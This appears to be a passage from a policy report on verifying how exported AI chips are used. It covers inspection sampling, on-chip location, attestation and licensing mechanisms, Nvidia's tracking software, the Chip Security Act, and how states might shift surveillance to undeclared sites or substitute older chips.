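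Picking a bad chip helps only if the inspector can recognise it. A missing chip leaves an empty slot or a serial number that doesn't match, but a misused chip is in the right slot with the right number. If the inspector could recognise only one in ten of the misused chips in the sample, the chance of finding any would fall to about 10%.

The sample also has to be spread across the site, because chips that belong to one ministry may well be together. The 10,000 chips would fill 139 racks, and 200 random chips would be in about 100 of them. If all 50 misused chips were in one rack, inspectors who saved effort by checking three complete racks, or 216 chips, would have only a 3 in 139 chance (about 2%) of choosing that rack.

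### Custody and misuse

Checking custody, which means confirming that the buyer still has the goods, is much easier than finding out whether the buyer misuses them. For example, a police force can keep every imported rifle in its armoury between shifts and still fire those rifles at demonstrators.

American monitoring of arms exports is better suited to custody. Congress's audit office, GAO, reviewed BIS's checks on exported firearms and described their purpose as reducing the risk of diversion. The State Department runs a separate programme for military equipment, Blue Lantern, which is also supposed to confirm that recipients use the equipment for its agreed purpose. In fiscal year 2025 it rated 27% of more than 350 closed cases unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The leading reasons were:

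- refusal to cooperate (55 cases)
- an unreliable party or damaging information about it (29)
- no confirmation that the goods had been ordered or received (20)
- no confirmation that the foreign party existed (9)
- insecure storage (5).

None of these is a finding that the recipient used the equipment against the wrong people, although the "damaging information" might include such cases.

The rating system adds to the problem for AI chips because it measures compliance with export conditions, and no published condition for the Gulf shipments forbids domestic repression. An interior ministry that tracked dissidents on properly bought chips at the declared address could therefore deserve a favourable rating, even from better-trained officers. To change that rating, the exporter would have to write a condition on domestic use and give officers the right to examine the evidence.

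### Why nuclear inspections are a poor model for past use

Nuclear inspectors can look for evidence of what happened before they arrived, because uranium and plutonium leave particles on walls, floors and equipment. Inspectors wipe the surfaces with cloths, and laboratories measure the particles' composition, which can show how highly the uranium was enriched. In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency found enriched uranium particles at a workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had renovated the building before letting inspectors take samples.

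A computation leaves little lasting physical evidence. The next job overwrites the chip's memory, and the heat is gone within minutes. A chip used for a year to match faces is physically much the same as one used to forecast rain. Deleted files may remain on a disk for a while, but inspectors can't read them if the tenant encrypted them and destroyed the key. Unless somebody protected the logs at the time, an inspector may find no trace of the work.

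The nuclear model is more useful for keeping track of the chips themselves. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a system in which states report the location and unique identifier of each advanced chip to an international organisation. Inspectors would then verify that there were not "many" chips at undeclared locations. That standard could miss phone surveillance, which needs only a few hundred chips. (Finding undeclared sites is a separate task.)

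Missile tests are a closer parallel to computing, since a test is over in minutes and outsiders can't reconstruct all of it afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that, under the START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the data that a missile transmitted during a test, along with any equipment needed to play it back. A data-centre operator could do the equivalent by sending its logs to an outside party every day, before it knows which days an inspector will ask about. The operator could still omit jobs from the logs, but it could no longer rewrite the logs after learning of a visit.

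### Resident inspectors, private auditors and periodic visits

The same 2025 proposal calls for continuous verification at declared clusters of chips, where operators would also declare their workloads. Its inspectors would be looking for dangerous AI training, not surveillance. But inspectors who worked at a site all year could collect logs daily, watch deliveries and notice when a new customer took over a hall, most of which an annual visitor would miss.

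Resident inspectors would be affordable for the largest sites. Kessler's budget request is for $179 million more to fund 370 more enforcement positions, or about $480,000 per position. Keeping one inspector on duty day and night takes about five people, which would cost $2.4 million a year at that rate, and probably more abroad. At an assumed $35,000 per chip, 35,000 chips cost about $1.2 billion, so a year of inspection would add 0.2% to the cost of the chips. Staffing is a tighter constraint than money, since BIS's 25 overseas officials could cover only five sites this way, leaving nobody for other checks.

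Resident inspectors also depend on the host state's goodwill, because it can cancel their visas. The state would probably suspect them of spying, with some reason, since they would be foreign officials with access to its computers. Periodic visits are easier for a state to accept. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each, under detailed rules. Such visits are better suited to counting missiles or chips, whose numbers change slowly, than to checking workloads, which can change within hours.

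Private auditors could visit more often without adding to BIS's staff. Nvidia reportedly asked Dell and Super Micro to check that customers in South-East Asia still had the Nvidia-powered servers they had bought, according to *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025). That was another check of custody, and the companies were checking on their own customers. An auditor hired by the operator has a similar incentive to find little. The exporter could reduce this incentive by choosing the auditor, collecting the fee from the operator and changing firms every few years. But an auditor with other clients in the country would still have reason to avoid offending its government.

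Government employees can have divided loyalties too. Staff of the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports, carry out some of BIS's firearms checks. GAO warned that without guidance, BIS could not be confident that these employees were qualified and impartial.

Local staff may face the greatest risk. A technician who tells a foreign inspector about a secret police project could go to prison, and the inspector probably couldn't prevent it. Protection is incomplete even in the United States. *Johnson in Committee* (2026), from Congresswoman Julie Johnson's office, says that she questioned Kessler in July about the lack of whistleblower protections for export-control violations. Such protections would do little for Emirati or Saudi employees in their own countries.

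Periodic visits make informants easy to identify, because managers know who met the inspector and when. An inspector can interview everyone on a shift for the same length of time and with the same questions, so that no one stands out. Resident inspectors talk to staff every day, which makes any single conversation less conspicuous, although a state that monitors its citizens would presumably monitor the inspectors too. Anonymous reports from outside the site may be safer. Singapore began its investigation of servers shipped to Malaysia after an anonymous tip.

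An inspector can also use testimony without citing it. If a technician says the police use the third hall, the inspector can request the power readings, customer records and network bills for every hall, and build the case on those.

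## What could mechanisms built into chips add?

Inspectors see a data centre for a few days at a time, and only if the host state lets them in. A mechanism built into the chips could report all year without anyone entering the building. Researchers have proposed several, mostly to catch smugglers or to limit the training of very powerful models. The table compares four of them. Its readiness ratings largely follow *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

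| Mechanism | Question it helps with | Status in late 2026 | Tampering it must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Where | Possible with software on existing chips | Theft of a chip's signing key; false timings |
| Attestation | What kind | In commercial use for cloud security, but not secure enough against a state that holds the machines | Key theft; physical attacks on the processor |
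| Renewable licences | None, but they can enforce a decision | Proposal; the strongest versions need new chips | Forged or reused licences; bypassed circuits |
| Flexible hardware guarantees | What kind; possibly where | Proposal; needs new hardware | Opening the protective enclosure; faults in the unit inside it |

### Location verification

No signal can travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to respond to a message limits how far it can be from the sender. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip responded, and measures how long the response took.

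Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the routers and the signing take time. An operator can delay the answer to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer without a faster connection. Radio waves travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres a millisecond, so a cautious verifier would use a limit of 1,500 kilometres.

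A server in Dubai could easily confirm this way that a chip is not in China, because the nearest Chinese territory is more than 2,000 kilometres away and even a radio signal would take over 13 milliseconds to make the round trip. Telling one building in Abu Dhabi from another would be much harder, because moving a chip 20 kilometres across the city changes the round trip by about 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays could hide. More servers would narrow the area, but probably not enough to distinguish an approved campus from an interior ministry building.

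The method is cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Keeping one resident inspector on duty day and night for a single year would cost more. Brass and Aarne also found that Nvidia's H100 already has protected hardware that could sign the answers.

A thief who extracted a chip's key could put the key in a cheap computer near the landmark server and move the chip anywhere. The server also has to be outside the host state's control, or the state could falsify the timings. A chip with no outside connection, such as one in a sealed government server room, can't respond at all. The lack of response would justify a visit but wouldn't be evidence of diversion.

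### Attestation

Cloud tenants use attestation to check that an operator hasn't tampered with a machine. An exporter would use it to check the operator and the tenant. On an H100 the process works roughly as follows:

1. Nvidia fuses a secret key into the chip when it makes it.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, has a valid signature. It also computes a hash of what it has loaded.
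3. The verifier sends a new random number, so that the operator can't pass off an old report as a current one.
4. The chip signs the number together with the hashes, and the verifier compares the hashes with those of known software.

The AI chip's report covers only the chip's own software. A face-matching program starts on the server's main processor, so that processor would have to produce a second report covering the operating system and the program. The program must also be unable to load anything else, because if the exporter approved a general tool that runs any model it receives, the report would look the same whether the tool was running a weather forecast or a face search.

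If those gaps were closed, attestation could support a list of permitted software. A report that included an unlisted program would show a breach, and a missing report might too, if the agreement required one from every chip. But attestation can't distinguish lawful from repressive uses of the same software. For example, it can show that somebody loaded an approved speech model, but not whose calls it is transcribing.

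The security record of such systems is mixed. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's technology for running programs in a protected part of the processor. One attack, Plundervolt, caused errors by manipulating the processor's voltage. Another, SGAxe, recovered the keys that sign attestations, which an attacker can use to sign false reports about what software is running. A host state would be a more dangerous attacker than most, because it could keep the machines for years and take some apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the gap between commercial attestation and what governments would need "substantial but narrowing".

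### Renewable licences

A renewable licence is a signed digital file that lets a chip keep working for a limited time or a limited amount of computing. It is separate from the export licence that permits the sale. The most detailed design in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is by Petrie, who proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls some circuitry that the chip can't work without, and holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes.

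To refill the allowance, the block generates a random number. The issuer signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature against a key permanently written into the chip. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence, unless the owner can make the block generate the same number twice. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its circuitry and the chip fails. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

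Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described a milder version in which a chip with an expired licence slows to 1% of its normal performance. That would cripple a large training run, but it may not be enough to stop surveillance. A site with 35,000 chips would still have the computing power of 350, and 250 are enough to transcribe a million phone calls an hour. An exporter worried about repression would need the chips to stop completely, or almost completely.

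A licence contains no information about how anyone uses the chip, so it doesn't help answer any of the four questions. It would be useful after a reporter, an inspector or an operator had found misuse. When the New York Times described the police computing centre in Urumqi, Intel and Nvidia had no way to disable the chips they had sold. If the chips had needed a new licence every three months, the issuer could have disabled them within three months of the article by withholding the next one. Unlike location verification, this method doesn't need an outside connection, because a technician could carry the licence file into a sealed server room.

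But a licence applies to a whole chip, while misuse happens in particular jobs. If 250 of an operator's 35,000 chips were transcribing tapped calls, the issuer could refuse to renew the licences for those 250, but the operator could move the work to other chips. Refusing to renew all 35,000 licences would stop the surveillance, but it would also cut off every hospital and university that uses the site. Shorter licences would allow a faster response, but would also increase the risk that a fault in the renewal system shuts down lawful work.

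The strong version can't be added to existing chips, so the GB300s now going to the Gulf would never have it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms that count and limit computing, and that the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If the work started in 2027, they would reach that point between 2032 and 2035.

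### Flexible hardware guarantees

Flexible hardware guarantees would put a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor". If an operator tried to load a model, the guarantee processor could compute the model's hash, check it against the agreed rules, and allow or block the model. It could also count operations, record which data a model was trained on, and sign a report for an outside verifier. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could agree on new rules after the chips had shipped.

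If someone broke into the enclosure, sensors would erase the secret keys or blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. Guarding one processor this way is easier than protecting thousands of blocks spread across a chip, but one successful attack would defeat every rule on that chip. The designers recommend open-source security components so outsiders can look for flaws and hidden functions.

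This mechanism could reveal more than the other three about what kind of computation a chip is doing. It still couldn't enforce a rule such as "do not track dissidents", because the guarantee processor would receive only numbers representing faces, which don't show whether a face belongs to a dissident. It could enforce a narrower rule, for example that every face on a watch list must have a court's electronic signature, but this would protect dissidents only to the extent that the court refused to sign for them.

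Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the design, are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. High physical security could take several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through another processor.

The same paper argues that governments should aim for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, because no chip can be completely tamper-proof against a state. Seals on nuclear equipment also work by showing evidence of tampering. But someone has to check a seal in person, so the exporter would still need inspectors.

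### Nvidia's location software

The mechanism closest to routine use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which the company announced in December 2025. It was optional for customers at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" providers (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that such companies in South-East Asia have to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

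Nvidia's fleet intelligence software is free and open source. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia markets it as a way for companies to locate their chips, monitor their health and check their integrity cryptographically. According to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026), the software uses readings from the servers and communication delays to judge whether chips are at an authorised site.

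These descriptions come largely from Nvidia, which also says the software runs on more than 100,000 chips. That figure doesn't measure how reliably the software detects that a chip has moved. An independent test would give a hostile team full control of some servers, have the team move them to another country, and check whether the reports were still correct. Publishing the code helps outsiders look for security flaws, but it doesn't replace such a test.

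Nvidia has been cautious about what the software can do. It confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country chips were in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). On 3 December, a year after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had deployed the software to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

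The new requirement may not apply to the customers of most concern. G42's cloud business, Core42, seems to fit the description of a neocloud. An Emirati ministry that buys its own chips, as the July 2026 rule allows, isn't a cloud provider.

### G42's monitoring system

G42 has announced its own system for monitoring its American chips with geolocation and cryptographic tracking. In principle, this could give the exporter a continuous record of which chips are on the Abu Dhabi campus, and it would be much cheaper than reading serial numbers off nearly 500 racks.

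How much an outsider could rely on geolocation and tracking data depends on who holds the keys and receives the reports. If the chips sign their answers and send them directly to an American landmark server, G42 would have difficulty forging them. If G42 collects the data and forwards a summary, the exporter has to trust a company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. In either case, geolocation and tracking address the risk that chips leave the Emirates. They wouldn't identify a police force among G42's tenants unless G42 linked the tracking data to its customer records and shared both.

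### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make some form of verification compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill record copied in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment of a Supermicro co-founder over alleged smuggling, a week before the vote, had given the bill new urgency.

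In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed the bill among three chip bills expected to be part of the Senate's annual defence bill. Congress was still considering the chip bill in mid-November, and the final text of the defence bill was expected in December.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. The mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that periodic on-site audits would count, and that the department could choose them over timed signals from the chips. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have accepted periodic certificates from American companies that keep continuous,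 secure control of the chips. Microsoft could probably have provided such a certificate for its own cloud region in the UAE, but Humain, as a Saudi company running its own machines, could not.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The bill's purpose is a more serious limitation for detecting domestic repression, because the mechanism has to show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". A chip at the approved address meets that standard however it is used. The wording also seems to cover only chips exported or transferred after the requirement takes effect, which could leave out tens of thousands already installed in the Gulf.

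### Objections and replies

Chipmakers' main public objection is about security. In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips should not have "kill switches", which would let somebody disable them remotely, or backdoors, which are hidden ways to access them. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports the company's argument that hackers could exploit both. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

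Supporters reply that the bill doesn't require either feature. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could of course do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. But Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least at the country level.

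The reply about kill switches is convincing for location checks, which only need the chip to sign a number. It doesn't work for renewable licences, because they are designed to stop the chip. These licences would also create new targets for attackers. Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could keep banned chips running, and someone who disabled the renewal servers for long enough could stop lawful chips around the world.

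Even a perfectly secure shut-off would be hard for a host state to accept. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the main objection to remote shut-off political, since whoever controls it gains leverage over every country that depends on the chips. An American president could threaten to let the licences lapse during an unrelated dispute over oil or tariffs. Petrie and colleagues suggest sharing control among several governments. Letting a majority approve each renewal would prevent any one government from stopping the chips, which a unanimity rule would allow. Nobody has yet designed a shared-control arrangement in detail.

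Customers may also distrust chips that report to a foreign government. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against adding tracking features and possible backdoors, according to Vietnam Star. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects verification to increase sales, because officials could approve more exports if they knew where the chips went. Comments from a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with customers in Malaysia, lend this view some support. The executive told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval, though new compliance rules were slowing honest buyers.

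That bargain works only if the exporter has something to offer. Emirati government agencies can already receive advanced chips without a licence, so they have little reason to accept monitoring in return for easier approval. The United States would have to make the mechanism a condition of future supplies, or negotiate it when G42 seeks to keep its favoured status beyond April 2027.

Finally, the exporter could misuse what it learns. The action fund says that location checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That claim is plausible if the exporter learns only a chip's identity and rough distance from a server. Attesting every program would reveal much more, including what a foreign company is developing or which software a defence ministry uses. An agreement could limit what the exporter learns by having an independent body receive the reports and disclose only violations,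 although the host state would have to trust that body too.

An exporting government might also do nothing with evidence of repression. The Commerce Department approved G42's chip purchases despite the reports about the ToTok app. With renewable licences, a government that made the same judgment could keep renewing them.

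## Could a state do the work at other facilities?

A state that expects the exporter to watch its imported chips could arrange its surveillance around them. It could:

- move some of the exported chips to a site it hasn't declared
- train a model at the inspected site, then run it on other machines
- put civilian work on the exported chips, which frees older or Chinese-made chips for the security services.

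Moving chips normally breaks an export condition. Running the model elsewhere breaks a condition only if the exporter restricted where the model could go. Shifting the civilian work (substitution) breaks no condition on the exported chips.

### Moving chips to an undeclared site

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the American think tank IAPS, says it is nearly impossible to verify who uses American chips, and for what, once they are in China. One reason is that somebody could quietly redirect them. American officials have better access in the Gulf, but location verification can't reliably tell one building in Abu Dhabi from another, so officials would have to notice that chips were missing when they next counted serial numbers.

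A state could do this work elsewhere by diverting very few chips. About 31 GB300s, less than 0.1% of a 35,000-chip delivery, could transcribe a million phone calls an hour. Chips fail in normal use, so an operator could report 31 working chips as broken and send them to the interior ministry. To prevent this, the exporter would have to demand the return of chips reported as broken or watch the operator destroy them.

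In the UAE, such a transfer may not even break the rules, because the July 2026 rule approves government agencies as recipients alongside G42.

### How investigators look for undeclared sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, distinguishes undeclared chips inside a known data centre from those at a hidden site. Its methods are meant to detect the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. The paper mostly leaves out smaller uses, because checking them would require more precise methods and more intrusion into ordinary computers.

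That scope excludes a good deal of surveillance. The 250 A100s in the earlier estimate for phone calls are equivalent to about 80 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assessed methods for detecting sites equivalent to 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, so the phone system is smaller than its smallest case. Analysing video from a city's 100,000 cameras might take 2,000 to 3,000 H100s.

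**Chip accounting** uses sales records to trace each chip to its owner. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret buildings, partly because few companies make the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, but they would consider exempting users with few chips, and that exemption could cover a secret police force with two racks.

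Existing chips are a bigger problem. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. From these figures, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Their analysis leaves out gaming cards and ordinary processors, which can run smaller speech and vision models.

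**Supplier records** can reveal a site through its other equipment, such as cooling units and transformers, especially when that equipment is unusual. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could technically hide the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea. The best ways to detect them would be to watch the few companies that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. Supplier records would be less useful for finding 80 chips, which a ministry could put in an office basement and cool with ordinary air conditioning.

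**Satellite images** reveal a data centre mainly through its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and typically has large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. They cite a test of an automatic classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

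Infrared images show heat, which can indicate whether a site is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but a host state can refuse to let drones fly. The heat from a small cluster would also be hard to distinguish from the heat of a restaurant kitchen or a laundry.

**Electricity records** might expose a data centre because its consumption hardly changes between day and night. But the phone system would draw only about 110 kilowatts, and millions of mid-sized commercial customers each draw a similar amount. Investigators would also need the cooperation of the electricity company, which the state may own. A state could disguise larger sites as heavy industry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that it hasn't been turned into a secret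 data centre.

**Checks of building design** come from nuclear inspections, where inspectors compare the plans with the building, ideally during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues propose the same for data centres. Such checks could expose an undeclared hall on the Abu Dhabi campus, but not a few racks in a police headquarters that inspectors have no right to enter.

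**Informants** may be the best chance of finding a small site. Even if three technicians could run the phone system, hundreds of officers might read the transcripts, and some of them might talk. Intelligence officers were among the sources who exposed Unit 8200's archive. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably detect small-scale use, because it needs so few people, but that argument is stronger for a secret research project than for surveillance.

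*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends anonymous reporting channels and suggests using financial records to spot people renting AI chips. It also proposes sting operations against chip owners willing to supply secret projects. Foreign investigators would struggle to run stings in a police state.

The table gives rough judgements of how well each method would work, partly based on the two papers' analyses.

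| Method | Phone calls (80 H100s) | One city's cameras (2,000 to 3,000) | A million cameras (20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Weak | Useful for newly exported chips | Strong for newly exported chips |
| Supplier records | Very weak | Some use | Useful |
| Satellite and infrared images | Almost useless | Unreliable | Good, unless the state disguises the site |
| Electricity records | Almost useless | Weak | Useful if the electricity company cooperates |
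| Building-design checks | Weak | Useful at known sites | Useful at known sites |
| Informants | Uncertain, but probably the best | Fairly good | Fairly good |

The ratings for a million cameras assume that the chips are all in one place. Software can analyse each camera's footage separately, so a state could spread 20,000 chips over 200 police stations. Each station would have only 100 chips, about as many as the phone system has.

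Finding a building also doesn't reveal what happens inside. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it. Epoch AI's project looks for large American data centres, which have planning documents and news coverage that a secret police site would lack.

### Training in one place and running the model in another

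Chinese engineers have already shown that a company can train a model abroad and take it home. In March 2025 four of them flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Huang and Lin (2025) say in the Wall Street Journal report *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* that the drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers later brought several hundred gigabytes of results back to China, including the model's parameters, the numbers set by training.

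The engineers spent more than eight weeks before the trip preparing the data and the training program, because they expected major changes to be hard to make once the data was abroad. They carried the data on drives because sending it over the internet could take months. At 100 megabits a second, 80 terabytes would take 74 days.

The finished model is much easier to move. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. It fits on a memory stick, and the same connection could send it in about 19 minutes. A data centre that transcribed a million calls an hour would send out 14 gigabytes of text in about five hours, so the operator might not notice the transfer.

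Customer vetting didn't stop the company, which had rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors tightened their checks on end users, the data centre asked the company to use a Malaysian entity instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent.

Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It also said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods there and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

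This is one newspaper's account of a company it didn't name, and nothing in it suggests that the model was for surveillance. But a speech or face-recognition model would be no harder to carry.

The model can also run on a different make of chip, although engineers may have to adapt it. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, describes DeepSeek as dependent on American chips for training while it adapts its models to run on Chinese ones. A state could similarly train a national speech model on exported chips under inspection, then give a copy to the interior ministry to transcribe tapped calls on other chips. The inspectors could truthfully report that nobody had transcribed tapped calls at the training site.

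An exporter could forbid the operator from moving models off the site, but the rule would achieve little, since the state could download an open-weight speech model and adapt it elsewhere on a few chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre, so that a verifier can monitor every copy. This is reasonable for an American company's most powerful model, but a state that has paid to train its own model will expect to use it in hospitals, schools and ministries.

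### Substitution, with a small example

Suppose a state owns 1,000 A100s. The weather service and hospitals use 900 of them, and the police use the other 100 to transcribe tapped calls. The state then imports 300 newer chips, each as fast as three A100s, on the condition that only civilian bodies use them. It moves all the civilian work to the new chips and gives the 900 freed A100s to the police.

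| | Before the import | After the import |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian work | 900 A100s | 300 new chips |
| Police transcription | 100 A100s | 1,000 A100s |
| Calls the police can transcribe in an hour | 400,000 | 4 million |

Suppose the exporter can see everything that happens on the 300 new chips. The chips are in the declared building, and only the weather service and the hospitals use them, to run forecasts and transcribe medical calls as the state declared. The exporter has true answers to all four questions and no breach to report, even though the police can now transcribe ten times as many calls as before.

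The exporter would have to monitor the old chips as well to see the change. It may have sold those chips years earlier without conditions, or they may have come from China. The exporter could require the state to scrap an equivalent amount of old computing power for every new chip, but the state would then have much less reason to buy.

#### When the effect is weak

The example assumes that a shortage of chips was limiting the police. If the state already had 900 idle A100s, the police could have used those, and the import would have added nothing to their capacity. The same is true if the police always get chips first, because the shortage then affects the hospitals and new chips mainly help patients.

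The police may also lack data. If their phone taps supply only 500,000 calls an hour, they need 125 chips, so they can use just 25 of the 900 freed chips. They may also lack the staff to act on what the software finds.

New chips don't always free old ones for other work. If a state uses the new chips for something it has never done before, such as training its first national model, a weather service that runs on A100s will still need them. Saudi officials describe Humain's chips partly as being for new work of this kind.

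Phone surveillance needs so few chips that most governments could probably find them without substitution. Substitution is likely to have a greater effect on video surveillance, which can take thousands of chips.

#### China's separate supplies

China has been moving towards this kind of division. In August 2025 the authorities discouraged companies from using Nvidia's H20 chips, especially for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Beijing would allow the faster H200 for commercial use, but not for the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure or state-owned companies, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

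Beijing's stated reason for the policy was security, not avoiding American checks. But if agencies follow the policy, an inspector who examined every H200 in China would find commercial users, while the police used Chinese chips.

Nvidia has used this separation in its own defence, saying that China "won't and never has relied on American chips for government operations", according to Daily Sabah's *China urges local firms to avoid using Nvidia's H20 chips*. The Nvidia chips in Urumqi's police computing centre seem to contradict the claim about the past.

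Substitution is plausible because Chinese chips are scarce, and a technology company that gets H200s may leave some Huawei chips for others. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* generously assumes that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, and estimates that they would provide only about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Analysts cited in Feng (2026), *Game-changer?*, said Beijing wanted the H200s to ease a temporary shortage of computing for training.

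So far the quantities inside China have been small. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that exports of H200s had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent have since received their first deliveries. Each reportedly has an American licence for up to 100,000 H200s, most of which must stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Neither report shows that the police received any chips that became available because companies had H200s to use instead.

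### Conditions on chips and conditions on conduct

An exporter can attach a condition to particular chips, for example that no police force may use them. It can also attach a condition to the country's conduct, for example that the exporter will stop supplying chips if the state records its citizens' calls without individual warrants. A condition on conduct applies whichever chips the police use.

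A condition on chips is easier to check and enforce fairly. The operator's records, the meter readings and the inspections all cover the same machines, and a breach is a specific event for which a company is responsible. The host state can comply without opening its police stations to foreigners, so it is more likely to agree. Baker and colleagues argue that verifying how customers use exported chips, instead of banning sales to whole countries, could let companies sell more while still meeting national-security goals.

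Substitution is the main argument against relying on such a condition. In the example, the state complied fully and still gained 900 chips for the police. A favorable inspection report could even be harmful if officials took it as evidence about the whole country rather than just 300 chips.

If the condition covered the state's conduct, the state would gain nothing by moving police work to older machines. Investigators could use evidence from any facility, or evidence unrelated to data centres, such as procurement notices, court files and released prisoners' testimony. If a phone-company engineer revealed that the police were recording everyone's calls, that would count against the state even if no exported chip had processed them.

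But the link between the exports and the harm is weaker. A government can jail dissidents without any AI, and cutting off its chips might hurt hospitals more than the police. The wording is also difficult, because a compliant court could issue a warrant for every citizen. And a country with a free press might look worse than one where nobody dares to report abuses. In the known cases, evidence of misuse took three to sixteen years to emerge, by which time the state could have all the chips it wanted. The exporter could then withhold only new chips, spare parts and support.

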